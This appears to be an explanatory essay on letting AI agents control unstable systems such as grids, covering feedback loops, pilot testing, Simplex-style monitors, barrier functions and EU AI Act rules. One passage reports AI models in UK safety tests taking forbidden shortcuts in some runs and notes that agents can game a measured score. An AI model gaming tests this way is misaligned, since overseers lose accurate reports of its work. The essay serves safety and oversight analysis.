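On 17 September 2026, New York State opened an audit of how its gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The US Department of Energy is paying for tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). If such tools work well, utilities will probably face the question Google faced in 2018 of whether a person still needs to carry out each recommendation.

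### When approval comes too late

Google's operators had five minutes per decision, which was enough time to approve each action. They gave up doing so because, as they told the developers, carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In faster systems, operators may not have time to approve each action, even if they are willing to do the work.

Suppose errors in a system double every minute, and a person takes five minutes to review a proposed correction. By the time they approve it, the error is 32 times as large as the one it was designed to correct. The AI could allow for the delay by calculating the correction that will be needed in five minutes, but the error in its estimate of the current state would also grow 32-fold in that time.

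The control engineer Gunter Stein explained the limit with a broomstick balanced on a hand. In a 1989 lecture, printed as *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) noted that a short stick falls faster than a long one. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length, a small tilt grows at the rate

λ = √(g/L).

For a stick one foot (30 centimetres) long, λ is about 6 per second, so the tilt doubles roughly every 0.12 seconds. Sticks shorter than about a foot and a half are much harder to balance because people's eyes and muscles can't correct the tilt fast enough.

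Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that a controller's bandwidth, the highest frequency at which it responds accurately, should be at least ten times λ. A controller with a delay of τ seconds has a bandwidth of roughly 1/τ, so λ should be no more than about 1/(10τ). The rule was not meant for human approvals, but by the same standard, someone who needs a minute for each approval can supervise only systems whose errors take about seven minutes or longer to double.

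People can still supervise a fast system by setting its goals and limits and deciding when it should stop. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England doubted that a person could oversee every action of a trading agent and suggested safeguards of this kind. But supervisors who no longer see each decision have to rely on the data the agent leaves behind.

### Learning from a system the agent controls

Those data become less informative as the agent gets better at its job. A thermostat shows why. Suppose a house would be as cold as the air outside without heating, and each unit of fuel warms it by 1°C:

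| Outside temperature | Fuel used | Inside temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 20 units | 20°C |
| 5°C | 15 units | 20°C |
| 10°C | 10 units | 20°C |

The inside temperature stays the same however much fuel the heating burns. A model trained on these records, with no information about how heating works, could infer that fuel has no effect on the inside temperature and recommend burning none to save money. The agent that switched off the grid's backup generators made the same kind of mistake. People had created the misleading records in that case, but an agent that controls a system successfully will produce misleading records itself.

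The share of training data that comes from equipment under the agent's control can grow quickly. A chart from Gamble and Gao shows the number of Google's training examples rising from about 12 million in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018. Roughly 85% of the July 2018 total dated from after the launch of direct AI control, though some of those examples may have come from equipment the AI wasn't running.

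A good controller keeps the system away from dangerous states, so it collects little data about them. An agent that never lets a server room go above 27°C has no records of what its actions would do at 40°C. It would have to rely on a simulator or older data in an emergency, when mistakes do the most damage.

The records may also be misleading because the agent has learned to score well on whatever is measured. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models took forbidden shortcuts in 11% to 14% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus did so in 9%. This behavior matters most when people judge an agent by a single number that it can improve without improving the system it controls.

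### Switching off an unstable system

When operators switch off the AI in a data centre, the ordinary rules take over and the temperature changes slowly. Operators of an unstable system have much less time to respond. Stein calls the controllers of such systems "operationally critical", meaning that the system is safe only while the controller works.

His main example is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable at some speeds that small errors in the angle of its nose grew at a rate of about 6 per second, like the tilt of the one-foot stick. No pilot could have flown it for long without automatic control.

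Suppose the main controller stops when the nose is 0.1 degrees from its proper angle. If nothing replaces the controller for t seconds, the error grows to

0.1 × e^(6t) degrees.

| Time without control | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.18 degrees |
| 0.5 seconds | 2 degrees |
| 1 second | 40 degrees |

(The formula holds only for small angles, so the last figure just means that the aircraft is out of control.)

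Suppose the backup can turn the nose back by at most 12 degrees per second. An error of 2 degrees grows at 6 × 2 = 12 degrees per second, so the backup can't correct a larger error. An error of 0.1 degrees reaches 2 degrees in (1/6) ln(2/0.1), or about half a second, which is how long the backup has to take over. This is the formula for the forecast horizon, with the largest error the backup can correct in place of the largest tolerable forecast error.

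The example also shows a drawback of limiting how hard a controller can push. With half its maximum push, the backup could recover only from errors of up to 1 degree. A limit that keeps an agent from damaging a stable system can also keep it from rescuing an unstable one. Limits on speed have the same effect. A Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed in 1989 after oscillations that arose partly because its control surfaces couldn't move as fast as the control program required. Engineers redesigned the program, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

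### A backup that does not fail the same way

Engineers often protect critical controllers by running several copies and using the majority's output. To survive f failures, they need 2f + 1 copies, so that the working ones can outvote the rest. This protects against broken hardware but not against a design error, because every copy produces the same wrong output at the same time. The X-29 therefore had three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones, and the Space Shuttle had four matching digital channels and a different fifth one.

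For an AI agent, a second copy of the same model would be a poor backup, and a different model might not be much better. The language models that Ross and colleagues tested made related trading decisions whether or not they came from the same company. Google's use of ordinary automatic rules is closer to Stein's advice. People can serve as the backup only if they are fast enough and still know how to run the system, and they are less likely to know how the longer the AI has been running it for them.

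An emergency stop can be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where steam strengthened the reaction, which then made more steam. From the records of the 1986 accident, Stein estimates that the growth rate λ was between 1.5 and 2 per second, so the power doubled in less than half a second. Even at full speed, the control rods went in too slowly. Stein argues that automatic circuits could have shut down the reactor in time if the operators had not disabled them earlier that night.

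In 1992, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency put more of the blame on the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When rods that were almost fully withdrawn began to move in, the graphite displaced water and briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. Pressing the emergency button therefore increased the power it was supposed to cut. The rods worked normally in other conditions, so a shutdown test would have revealed the problem only if someone had run it in the conditions where shutdown mattered most.

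### People also misjudge delayed feedback

None of this shows that people would do better. In the beer game, a classroom exercise that the management scientist John Sterman analysed in a 1989 paper, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and deliveries take several weeks. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first, then 8 a week for the rest of the game. That single change caused orders to swing wildly, with factory orders peaking at an average of 32 cases a week. Teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

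Sterman found that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the player orders an extra 12 cases every week until the first ones arrive, 48 extra cases will come. The batteries on the Dutch grid that reacted to old figures overshot for the same reason. Afterwards, many players blamed the customers and drew customer demand as rising and falling, though it had changed only once.

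Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play one of the four roles in the beer game, a supply-chain simulation. The agent ordered almost optimally when its simulated teammates followed a sensible rule. When they ordered the way people do, it did better than the rule would have in its place. But the teammates did not adapt to the agent, whereas real companies might.

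Refusing to let machines act also has drawbacks. The X-29 could not have flown without automatic control, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, supporters of AI complain that years of rejection by regulators have discouraged utilities from adopting tools that could make equipment last longer and speed up the response to power cuts. Some of them work with the vendors, so they have an interest in saying this. But a regulator that counts only the accidents AI causes will overlook outages that AI could have shortened.

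### Requisite variety

Whether the controller is a person or a machine, it needs enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. In its simplest form,

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The formula assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If a grid faces 12 kinds of disturbance and its operator has 4 responses, the operator can't reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than 3. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operator needs 12 responses.

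*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies this law to AI. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough variety; and parts whose goals don't conflict. Variety includes speed. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. An operator who approves actions too slowly has the same problem.

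Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A utility's engineers may be able to run the grid by hand, but that ability is of little use if its procedures never let them practise or take over. AI can reduce people's variety by letting skills fade or by replacing staff, and it can increase the number of disturbances they have to handle, as when fake evidence floods a court. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. In the Dutch oscillations, for example, TenneT struggled to steady the grid although no battery owner controlled it.

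The framework is more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring them. Chin and colleagues let each user decide what counts as reliable, so a grid operator can't use the framework to determine how many responses are enough or how fast they must be. Their definition of loss of control is also very broad. They say that loss of control in this sense has long existed, which makes it harder to identify the cases where AI adds a new danger.

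Rules that keep an AI agent's behaviour in line with its owner's goals usually also reduce the number of disturbances it can handle. Google accepted this tradeoff when it restricted its cooling system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, an early form of staged deployment. A data centre can safely start with tight limits because a cautious setting only wastes some electricity, but in an unstable system, limits that are too tight can cause the failure.

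## Testing and limiting a system that changes its own data

An operator needs to know how strongly an agent's actions change the system to decide how tightly to limit the agent. The usual tests before deployment can't measure this because the model's forecasts can't affect the outcomes. A backtest runs the model on past data and compares its forecasts with what happened. In a shadow run, the model receives live data but nobody acts on its output.

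In the earlier example, the outcome averages 10 + bθ, where θ is the forecast and b is the feedback gain. During a shadow run, nobody acts on the forecast, so the outcome averages 10 whatever the gain is, and a run of any length will show that 10 is the correct forecast. After launch, that forecast is still correct if the gain is 0, but if the gain is −1.5, acting on it lowers the average outcome to −5. The shadow run produces the same data in both cases, so no analysis of those data can tell them apart.

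Any effects of an older model's forecasts in past data show only how people responded to that model when it was used as much as it was then. Fybish and Susnjak note that supervised learning assumes a fixed data distribution, and that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Why a successful pilot can mislead

A pilot, in which a small share of people act on the forecast, does contain feedback, but may contain too little to cause trouble. Suppose the gain would be −1.5 if everyone acted on the forecast, and that each person contributes equally to the response. If 10% of people take part, the gain is only −0.15. The table shows what happens to a forecast that starts 1 unit away from the correct value when the developer repeatedly refits it:

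| Share of people acting on the forecast | Feedback gain | Correct forecast | Size of the error after five refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 8.70 | Under 0.001 |
| 50% | −0.75 | 5.71 | 0.24 |
| 60% | −0.90 | 5.26 | 0.59 |
| 70% | −1.05 | 4.88 | 1.28 |
| 100% | −1.50 | 4.00 | 7.59 |

The pilot looks excellent because each refit removes 85% of the remaining error. But refitting becomes unstable once more than two-thirds of people act on the forecast, even without any change to the model.

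This dilution affects outcomes that people share, such as a price, the balance of a grid or the traffic on a road. It matters much less when each person's outcome depends mainly on their own treatment. If a hospital tries a model on a tenth of its patients, those patients experience its full effect, and the hospital can compare them with the rest. A grid operator can't compare batteries that follow a new forecast with batteries that don't in the same way, because they all share one grid.

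### Using a pilot to measure the gain

A pilot is more useful for measuring the gain than for checking whether the system stays stable. The developer can switch randomly between two forecasts, such as 8 and 9, and compare the outcomes. If 10% of people take part and the higher forecast lowers the average outcome by 0.15, dividing that change by 10% gives an estimated gain of −1.5 at full adoption.

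The division also multiplies any error by ten. If the pilot's gain could plausibly be between −0.25 and −0.05, the gain at full adoption could be between −2.5 and −0.5, so refitting might be stable or unstable. The pilot needs 100 times as many observations as a test at full adoption to give an equally precise estimate. Using forecasts that are further apart would make the estimate more precise, but it would also disturb the system more. If the developer refits as usual, the forecast soon stops changing, and the developer can learn almost nothing about the gain from the new data.

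The developer can still use this uncertain estimate to choose the next adoption level. If the gain at full adoption could be as strong as −2.5, adoption can rise to just under 40% without risking instability from refitting. A measurement at that level, with the same amount of random error, would narrow the range for the full-adoption gain to between −1.75 and −1.25. The developer would then know, while the system was still stable, that simple refitting is unsafe at full adoption.

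The calculation assumes that the response grows in proportion to the forecast and to the number of people taking part. Thresholds break both assumptions. In an example that Farina and Perdomo discuss, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. A pilot limited to forecasts between 0 and 0.4 will always produce an outcome of 1, so the measured gain will be zero. When the developer refits the model to those outcomes, the forecast becomes 1 and the outcome falls to 0. Both then keep switching between 0 and 1 with each refit.

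Adoption can have thresholds too. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 100 agents rarely caused a crash and 200 nearly always did. A pilot with 50 agents would have given little warning. It is safer to increase adoption in stages, measure the effects at each stage and remain able to reverse the increase than to rely on a single small pilot, although a threshold can still lie between two stages.

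### Confidence intervals under feedback

Measuring the gain also helps a developer judge how far to trust a refitted model. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. The usual methods for calculating this range assume that the data don't depend on the model.

With feedback, two things go wrong. An interval from a single refit describes the model that best fits the current data, whereas the developer may want to know where repeated refitting will end. Errors also carry over from one round to the next, because a slightly wrong model produces slightly different data for its successor. If the model is a single number, the variance of its error follows the rule

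next variance = b² × current variance + s²,

where s² is the variance due to random sampling in the current round. If b is between −1 and 1, the variance settles at s²/(1 − b²). With a gain of 0.57, intervals have to be about 1.22 times as wide as the latest data alone would suggest. With a gain of 0.95, they have to be more than three times as wide.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to models with many parameters. The method estimates the feedback by deploying slightly altered versions of the current model and comparing the data each produces. The alterations need to be large enough for their effects to be distinguished from noise, but small enough that the comparison still measures the response close to the current model.

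A test of the method used a simulated loan market in which higher interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, changing the data used to train the lender's next model. In the version with strong feedback, the gain near the stable model was about 0.57. A conventional 95% interval, calculated after one refit, contained the stable model only 4.43% of the time. After 20 rounds, intervals that left out errors inherited from earlier rounds contained it 92.11% of the time, and intervals from the full method contained it 96.60% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining until the model was close to stable, and the rest came from accounting for inherited errors.

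Gao and colleagues also tried the method on a system that learned when to use a language model's fast or slow mode. The system was trained on the best-scoring of its own sampled answers, so its choices shaped its later training data. This feedback was weak, and ignoring inherited errors made almost no difference.

The method assumes that the data change smoothly with the model and that the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. It therefore can't certify a system with a gain of −1.5 or find a threshold that the small alterations don't reach. It also needs one extra deployment per parameter in every round, unless the developer already knows how the data respond.

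### Damped updating

If measurements show that the gain is too strong, a developer can move the forecast only part of the way towards each new outcome. In the running example, the rule is

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + α(10 + bθ),

where θ′ is the next forecast and α is the share of the gap that each update closes. Ordinary refitting has an α of 1. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − b), so with a gain of −1.5 the multiplier is 1 − 2.5α. The forecast settles if this lies between −1 and 1, which means that α must be below 0.8.

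| α | Error multiplied by | Forecasts, starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.63 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 5, 3, 5, 3 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.88 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.13 |

With an α of 0.4, the forecast reaches the correct value at once, but choosing that α requires knowing the gain. A developer who knows only that the gain is no stronger than −3 can choose any α below 0.5. However, a very small α also makes the forecast adapt slowly when outside conditions change.

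Damping prevents overshooting but can't stop a runaway. If the gain is 1.5, each round multiplies the error by 1 + 0.5α, which is above 1 for every positive α. With an α of 0.1, the error grows by 5% per round instead of 50%. That may give people time to step in, but a forecast that feeds a bank run would still move further from the correct value with every update.

The safe α also depends on everyone else who uses the same signal. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the outcome averages 10 minus half the sum of all the forecasts. With three identical forecasters, each must keep α below 0.8, but with 18 the limit is 0.2. A forecaster that tested its updates with two competitors can therefore become part of an unstable group when more join, even if it changes nothing itself.

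### How many deployments it takes to find a stable model

Each update in these examples requires deploying a model and waiting for people to respond. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but change its model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore ask how few deployments can stabilise a feedback loop.

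As in their earlier work, the answer is a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable to within ε if no single model would have had an average loss more than ε lower on the data that the mixture produced. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, they show that

d × ln(1/ε)

deployments are enough, where d is the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is about 46. Their earlier method, based on no-regret algorithms, can need on the order of 1/ε² deployments, or 10,000. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 23 deployments under the new method but multiplies the older method's number by 100.

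The new method works by elimination. The developer deploys a model from the middle of the range of candidates and measures which direction of change would make it fit the resulting data better. That rules out roughly half the candidates. The developer repeats this with the remaining candidates, then calculates how often to use each of the models tried.

In the threshold example, a forecast of 0.5 produces an outcome of 1, which rules out lower forecasts. A forecast of 0.75 produces an outcome of 0, which rules out higher ones. Further tests lower the upper limit toward 0.5. If the system then forecasts 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The best single forecast for those data is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's error is 0.2505, so changing it would gain almost nothing.

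Randomising between models helps however people respond, as a game between a deployer and a critic shows. The deployer chooses a mixture of models, and the critic then names a single model that would have fitted the resulting data better. If the critic had to name its model first, the deployer could deploy that model and the critic would gain nothing. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the order of moves doesn't matter if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The deployer can therefore find a mixture that makes the critic's gain arbitrarily small.

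A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, and Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture leaves a gap of at least 0.25. They also prove that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better than d × ln(1/ε) deployments in the worst case, which means billions of deployments for a model with a billion parameters. The result is more useful for a lending formula or a pricing rule with a few adjustable numbers. Even there, every deployment in the search is a real intervention, so the search can cause harm before it finds a stable mixture. A stable mixture can also be a bad policy, just as the bus company's stable choice was to run no buses.

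### Caps, backup controllers and barriers

Engineers can also limit what an agent does, whatever it has learned. The simplest limit is a cap on the size of each action or on how fast actions can change. The agent proposes an action, and separate software reduces it to the cap if it is too large.

A cap can keep swings small without removing them. In the running example with a gain of −1.5, suppose the forecast may change by at most 1 per round. Starting from 5.5, it moves to 4.5 and then alternates between 3.5 and 4.5. Without the cap, the swings would grow without limit. This safeguard depends on small actions having small effects and on the cap being set to account for the number of agents.

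A more elaborate safeguard lets a simple controller take over from a complicated one. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build a simple backup controller and prove from which states it can bring the system back to safety.
2. The AI agent runs the system as long as it stays well within those states.
3. Before each action, a monitor calculates the worst state that the system could reach by the next check.
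4. If the backup could not recover from that state, the monitor blocks the action and hands control to the backup.
5. The agent regains control once the system is safely away from the boundary.

The handover has to come earlier than one might expect. In the earlier example of the unstable aircraft, errors grow at a rate of 6 per second, and the backup can correct up to 2 degrees by turning the nose at up to 12 degrees per second. Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and a faulty agent might push the wrong way at full force in between. After t seconds, an error of x degrees could then grow to

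(x + 2)e^(6t) − 2 degrees.

To keep this below 2 degrees, the backup has to take over at about 0.2 degrees, a tenth of what it can correct. If the monitor checks every hundredth of a second, the backup can take over as late as about 1.8 degrees. The agent's freedom therefore depends heavily on how fast the monitor works.

Simplex lets engineers use an agent they can't fully verify, but they must still verify the backup and the monitor. Their proof assumes accurate sensors, a correct model of the system and a known limit on outside disturbances.

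Control barrier functions adjust the agent's actions instead of replacing the agent. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. They then require every action to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the boundary itself h may not fall any further.

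Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C, so h is 27 minus the temperature, and suppose k is 0.1 per minute. At 22°C, the temperature may rise by at most 0.5°C per minute, and at 26°C by at most 0.1°C per minute. If the servers heat the room by 1°C per minute, the cooling at 26°C must remove at least 0.9°C per minute. If the agent proposes removing 0.5°C per minute, a filter raises that to 0.9°C, but it leaves a proposal of 1.2°C unchanged.

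The guarantee holds only if a permitted action always exists. If the cooling can lower the temperature by at most 2°C per minute and a fault makes the servers raise it by 3°C per minute, no setting will keep the room below 27°C for long. Engineers have to rule out such cases when they choose h, which again requires a good model and a limit on disturbances.

### When people adapt to the safeguard

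Both kinds of proof rely on a model of how the rest of the system behaves, and engineers usually base that model on data from before the safeguard existed. As in the Lucas critique, introducing the safeguard can change that behaviour, because people, unlike hot air, learn where the barrier is.

Some people will try to trigger the safeguard or avoid it. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms before leaving hospital. The monitor's readings then become unreliable, even though every sensor works. In a market, a simple backup is easy to verify and therefore easy to predict. If rivals know it will sell an agent's shares when the price falls to $90, they can sell first, push the price down to $90 and buy the shares back cheaply. Traders who expected the portfolio insurers to sell in 1987 had a similar reason to sell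 first.

Others may take fewer precautions because they feel protected. Suppose engineers prove that a backup can steady a grid as long as power companies keep 500 megawatts in reserve. After two calm years, the companies decide that 300 is enough and cut the reserve. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this grid because it assumed a reserve of 500 megawatts.

One defence is to base limits on what people could do rather than what they usually do. If 200 megawatts of batteries normally respond to a signal but 900 are connected, a backup designed for 900 will work whatever the owners learn or expect, until someone connects more. Designing for 900 also costs more and restricts the agent more. This approach offers less protection in markets, where the physical limits are much looser. An operator should also include the safeguard in the pilot, run the pilot long enough for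 people to discover how it works, and then measure the gain again.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (Springlex, 2024).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

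It is unclear whether an agent that runs a grid counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used only for optimisation or automation that doesn't affect safety. An explanatory note in the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, that could exclude an agent the grid can't run without. But *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, so systems that act on infrastructure can be covered.

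Software that trades electricity from a single battery for profit probably falls outside the definition, because its failure would hardly endanger anyone. The Dutch oscillations arose from many such installations working as their owners intended. A law that classifies systems one at a time can miss a danger that comes from their combined response.

For systems that do count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Providers must also make these systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They may use backup plans to do this, but the article doesn't require them.

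Article 15 addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after deployment. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The rule doesn't cover a model that stays fixed after deployment, even though its actions can make a grid swing just as strongly. It also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure the feedback, although developers would struggle to show without measurements that they had reduced the risk as far as possible.

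The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after deployment and report serious incidents. According to an explanatory note on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Oscillations that an operator brings under control might not qualify, even though they are the early warning a regulator would most want.

Article 15 also doesn't explicitly require providers to measure accuracy while people are acting on the system's output. A provider could therefore report results from a shadow run, which contains no feedback. The standards still in preparation could close this gap by requiring providers to report the estimated feedback gain, its uncertainty and the level of adoption at which they measured it.
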